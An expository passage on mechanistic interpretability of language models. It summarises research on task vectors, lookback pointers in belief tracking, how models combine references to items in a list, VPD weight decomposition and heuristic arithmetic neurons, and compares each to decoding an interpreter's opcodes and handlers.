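An opcode has the same meaning wherever it occurs and is separate from its operands. But *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that naturally formed task vectors are often weak and mixed with information about the query. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that written instructions and examples of the same task produce different vectors, which depend on partly different attention heads. So an auditor who has found a vector for a task can't assume it is the model's only way to select that task.

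### Looking up a drink by its number

A pointer records where something is instead of what it is. For example, Kinder's operand 01 means slot 1, whatever the slot contains. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a similar arrangement in Llama-3-70B. In a simplified version of the stories they used, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model then has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

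The model gives each person, object and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second. It stores copies of the corresponding person's and object's IDs with each drink. The question supplies the IDs for Carla and the cup, and attention matches them with the stored copies. This lookup returns only "the second drink", and another lookup then turns that into "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these lookups a lookback.

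To test this, they used another story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activations at the last token from this story into the original one:

| Where they copied the activations | New answer | What the activations contained |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 34 to 52 | beer | "the first drink" |
| After layer 56 | tea | "tea" |

"Beer" is wrong for both stories, so the model could only have reached it by applying a position from one story to the drinks in the other. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly, and the team reports similar results for two other models.

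Another experiment added a sentence saying whether one person could see the other. Between layers 24 and 31, changing the activations only at this sentence, or only at the question and answer, had no effect, but changing both did. A lookup would be expected to behave this way, because it fails if the pointer and the stored address no longer match.

### Twenty people and their drinks

With two people, a model needs to distinguish only "first" from "second". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and tested nine models with two to 72 billion parameters. In a short version of their task, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves. They then insert activations from a run in which Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The new answer depends on what the activations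 refer to:

| Reference | New answer |
|---|---|
| The second group | jam |
| The group containing Ann | ale |
| The word "pie" itself | pie |

The models used all three kinds of reference. Position worked well at the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups, as if a program had read slot 9 or 11 instead of slot 10.

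Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for how the references combine. If the position points to group p, the name to group l and the word to group r, then group i gets the score

score(i) = w · bell(i, p) + a · [i = l] + b · [i = r].

The term bell(i, p) is highest at group p and falls off on both sides, slowly in the middle of the list and quickly at the ends. A condition in square brackets equals 1 if true and 0 otherwise. The weight w is fixed, while a and b depend on the group's place in the list.

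They compared the formula's probabilities with those of the small model Gemma-2-2B, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The formula scored 0.95 on average. Exact position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.5 for giving every group the same probability. (The paper's summary calls the first result "95% agreement", but it measures how similar the probabilities are, not how often the answers match.)

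An auditor who tested only short lists would therefore find a clean pointer and expect it to work on longer ones. Wu and colleagues' transformer had a similar problem with programs of unusual length. For lists, the formula at least describes how the mechanisms combine.

### Splitting weights into parts

A handler's counterpart in a network should be a piece of the weights. Single neurons and attention heads are poor candidates because each may perform several functions or only part of one. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes learning how to divide the weights into parts. It defines a network's mechanisms as the set of parts that gives the shortest description of what the network does on each input.

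The original method needed as much memory for every part as for the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the parts much smaller. Each one belongs to a single weight matrix, the table of weights that turns one list of activations into another, and has the form

part(x) = u · (v · x).

The product v · x measures how strongly one pattern is present in the activations x, and the part adds u to the output in response. The matrix is the sum of its parts, which can outnumber its rows or columns.

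They tried this only on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a small language model and called the new method VPD. It trains the parts as follows:

1. A separate network predicts how necessary each part is at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1.
2. VPD multiplies each part by a number between g and 1. A part with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear.
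3. It runs the altered model and measures how far the output has moved from the original.
4. Training adjusts the parts and the predictions to reduce this error while keeping the values of g low.

The full training objective is

loss = β₁ · worst-case error + β₂ · random error + β₃ · necessity + β₄ · frequency + β₅ · remainder,

where the β's set the weight of each term. For the random error, VPD picks the multipliers in step 2 at random. For the worst-case error, it searches for the ones that do the most damage. The necessity term penalises high values of g, so the model has to manage with few parts on each input. The frequency term discourages parts that are needed often, because such a part may be doing two unrelated jobs. The remainder is whatever the parts leave out of the original weights.

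The search for damage is important because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose three parts contribute 5, 3 and −3 to an output. Removing the last two together leaves the output at 5, so they look unnecessary. But removing only the 3 changes the output to 2. VPD requires that the model can do without any combination of unnecessary parts, so it has to count both as necessary.

### How the parts compare with handlers

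A transformer has no jumps to mark the boundaries between handlers, so VPD has to learn where those boundaries are. The most similar software technique is program slicing, but slicing follows exact dependencies, whereas VPD estimates which parts matter from the effect of removing them.

The language model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD found 9,972 parts in use, and the model needed about 205 of them at each token. Some had a clear role. For example, one responded to the word "it" and another to forms of "to be", and the two combined in an attention layer to detect phrases like "it is". In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, all such parts were spread over several attention heads, so an analysis of single heads would have missed them.

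When the team gave VPD room for eight times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, though these runs used a different threshold for counting a part as in use. With two standard methods that describe activations, the number grew roughly in proportion to the room available. This is some evidence that the parts belong to the model and that it has a limited number of them, as an interpreter has a limited set of handlers. The team also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

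But a model reduced to the parts VPD marked as necessary predicted text only about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The unnecessary parts also weren't safe to remove in every combination. In a search for damaging combinations, the difference from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160, where 0 means no difference. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search may not be desirable. Even so, an auditor can't yet treat the parts VPD leaves out as irrelevant to the result.

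The parts are also much smaller than handlers. In Kinder's interpreter, one handler performs a whole addition before the next one runs. In the language model, about 205 parts contribute to a single prediction, and each does one multiplication inside one matrix. To describe an operation, an auditor would have to work out which parts act together.

### Parts that serve several tasks

Decoding a handler saves work only if the program uses it again. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared completing sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink with a task about coloured objects. The two tasks have no obvious overlap in language, but about 78% of the attention heads involved were the same, and the model used them in largely the same process.

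Other tasks, such as the additions and box questions that Rai and colleagues compared, share less. Even within arithmetic, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations were important for that operation alone. Reuse is common enough to be useful, but an auditor has to test for it in each pair of tasks.

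### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Nikankin and colleagues' main result is a problem for the whole search for instructions and handlers. They examined how four language models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, complete arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, and MLP neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern and raises the scores of certain numbers, but none of them subtracts. One neuron, for example, responds when the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

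A few such rules can together identify the answer to 226 − 68, although none of them calculates it. Suppose one rule adds support for numbers from 150 to 180, another for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The numbers 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, but only 158, the correct answer, also fits the third, so it gets the most support.

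For each arithmetic operation, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to a type of rule. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by only 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, because other rules still supported the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero. The same was true early in training, so the rules had not replaced an older, exact method.

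If this is how a model subtracts, synthesis from inputs and outputs would be misleading. Syntia would probably return x − y, which is short and usually right, but doesn't describe what the model does when it gets an answer wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, but these neurons gave the correct number slightly less support in total. The error therefore comes from adding up many small contributions, so an auditor couldn't point to one faulty instruction.

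### Evidence since 2024

Later work has found rules of thumb outside arithmetic. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studied how models decide which of two quantities is larger. For 2 km and 900 m, comparing only the units gives the right answer, while comparing only the numbers gives the wrong one. The study tested several such rules against the exact one by measuring how well each predicted the models' answers and how the models responded to causal interventions. The results favour the rules of thumb, but the paper warns that its methods can't rule out exact computation and that one model may use both. A good fit doesn't identify a single procedure, as with the exclusive-or network that had thousands of valid explanations.

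Nikankin's conclusion also has limits. The models in that study read a number such as 226 as a single token, whereas the method taught in schools works digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues say that models with one token per digit might work differently. They also chose the types of rule themselves, and counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped with a rule by more than 60%. Small networks trained only on a special kind of addition do learn a proper algorithm, but it is unclear whether this extends to large language models.

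A model can also choose an operation in a separate step and then carry it out by rules of thumb. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) explains that Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that language models solving word problems first form a representation of the operation, which stays the same when the wording changes, and then calculate. An auditor could hope to read the chosen operation from such a model, much as an analyst reads an opcode, even if there is no short program for the calculation.

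A short description can sometimes capture how overlapping rules combine. Gur-Arieh's formula, for example, predicts the combined effect of three ways of looking up a name, including many of the resulting mistakes. No comparable formula exists for the 3,200 subtraction neurons. VPD could perhaps separate their rules, but it would produce a long list. To check whether the model gets 226 − 68 right, an auditor would still have to add up the contributions of all the rules that apply, which is what running the model does.
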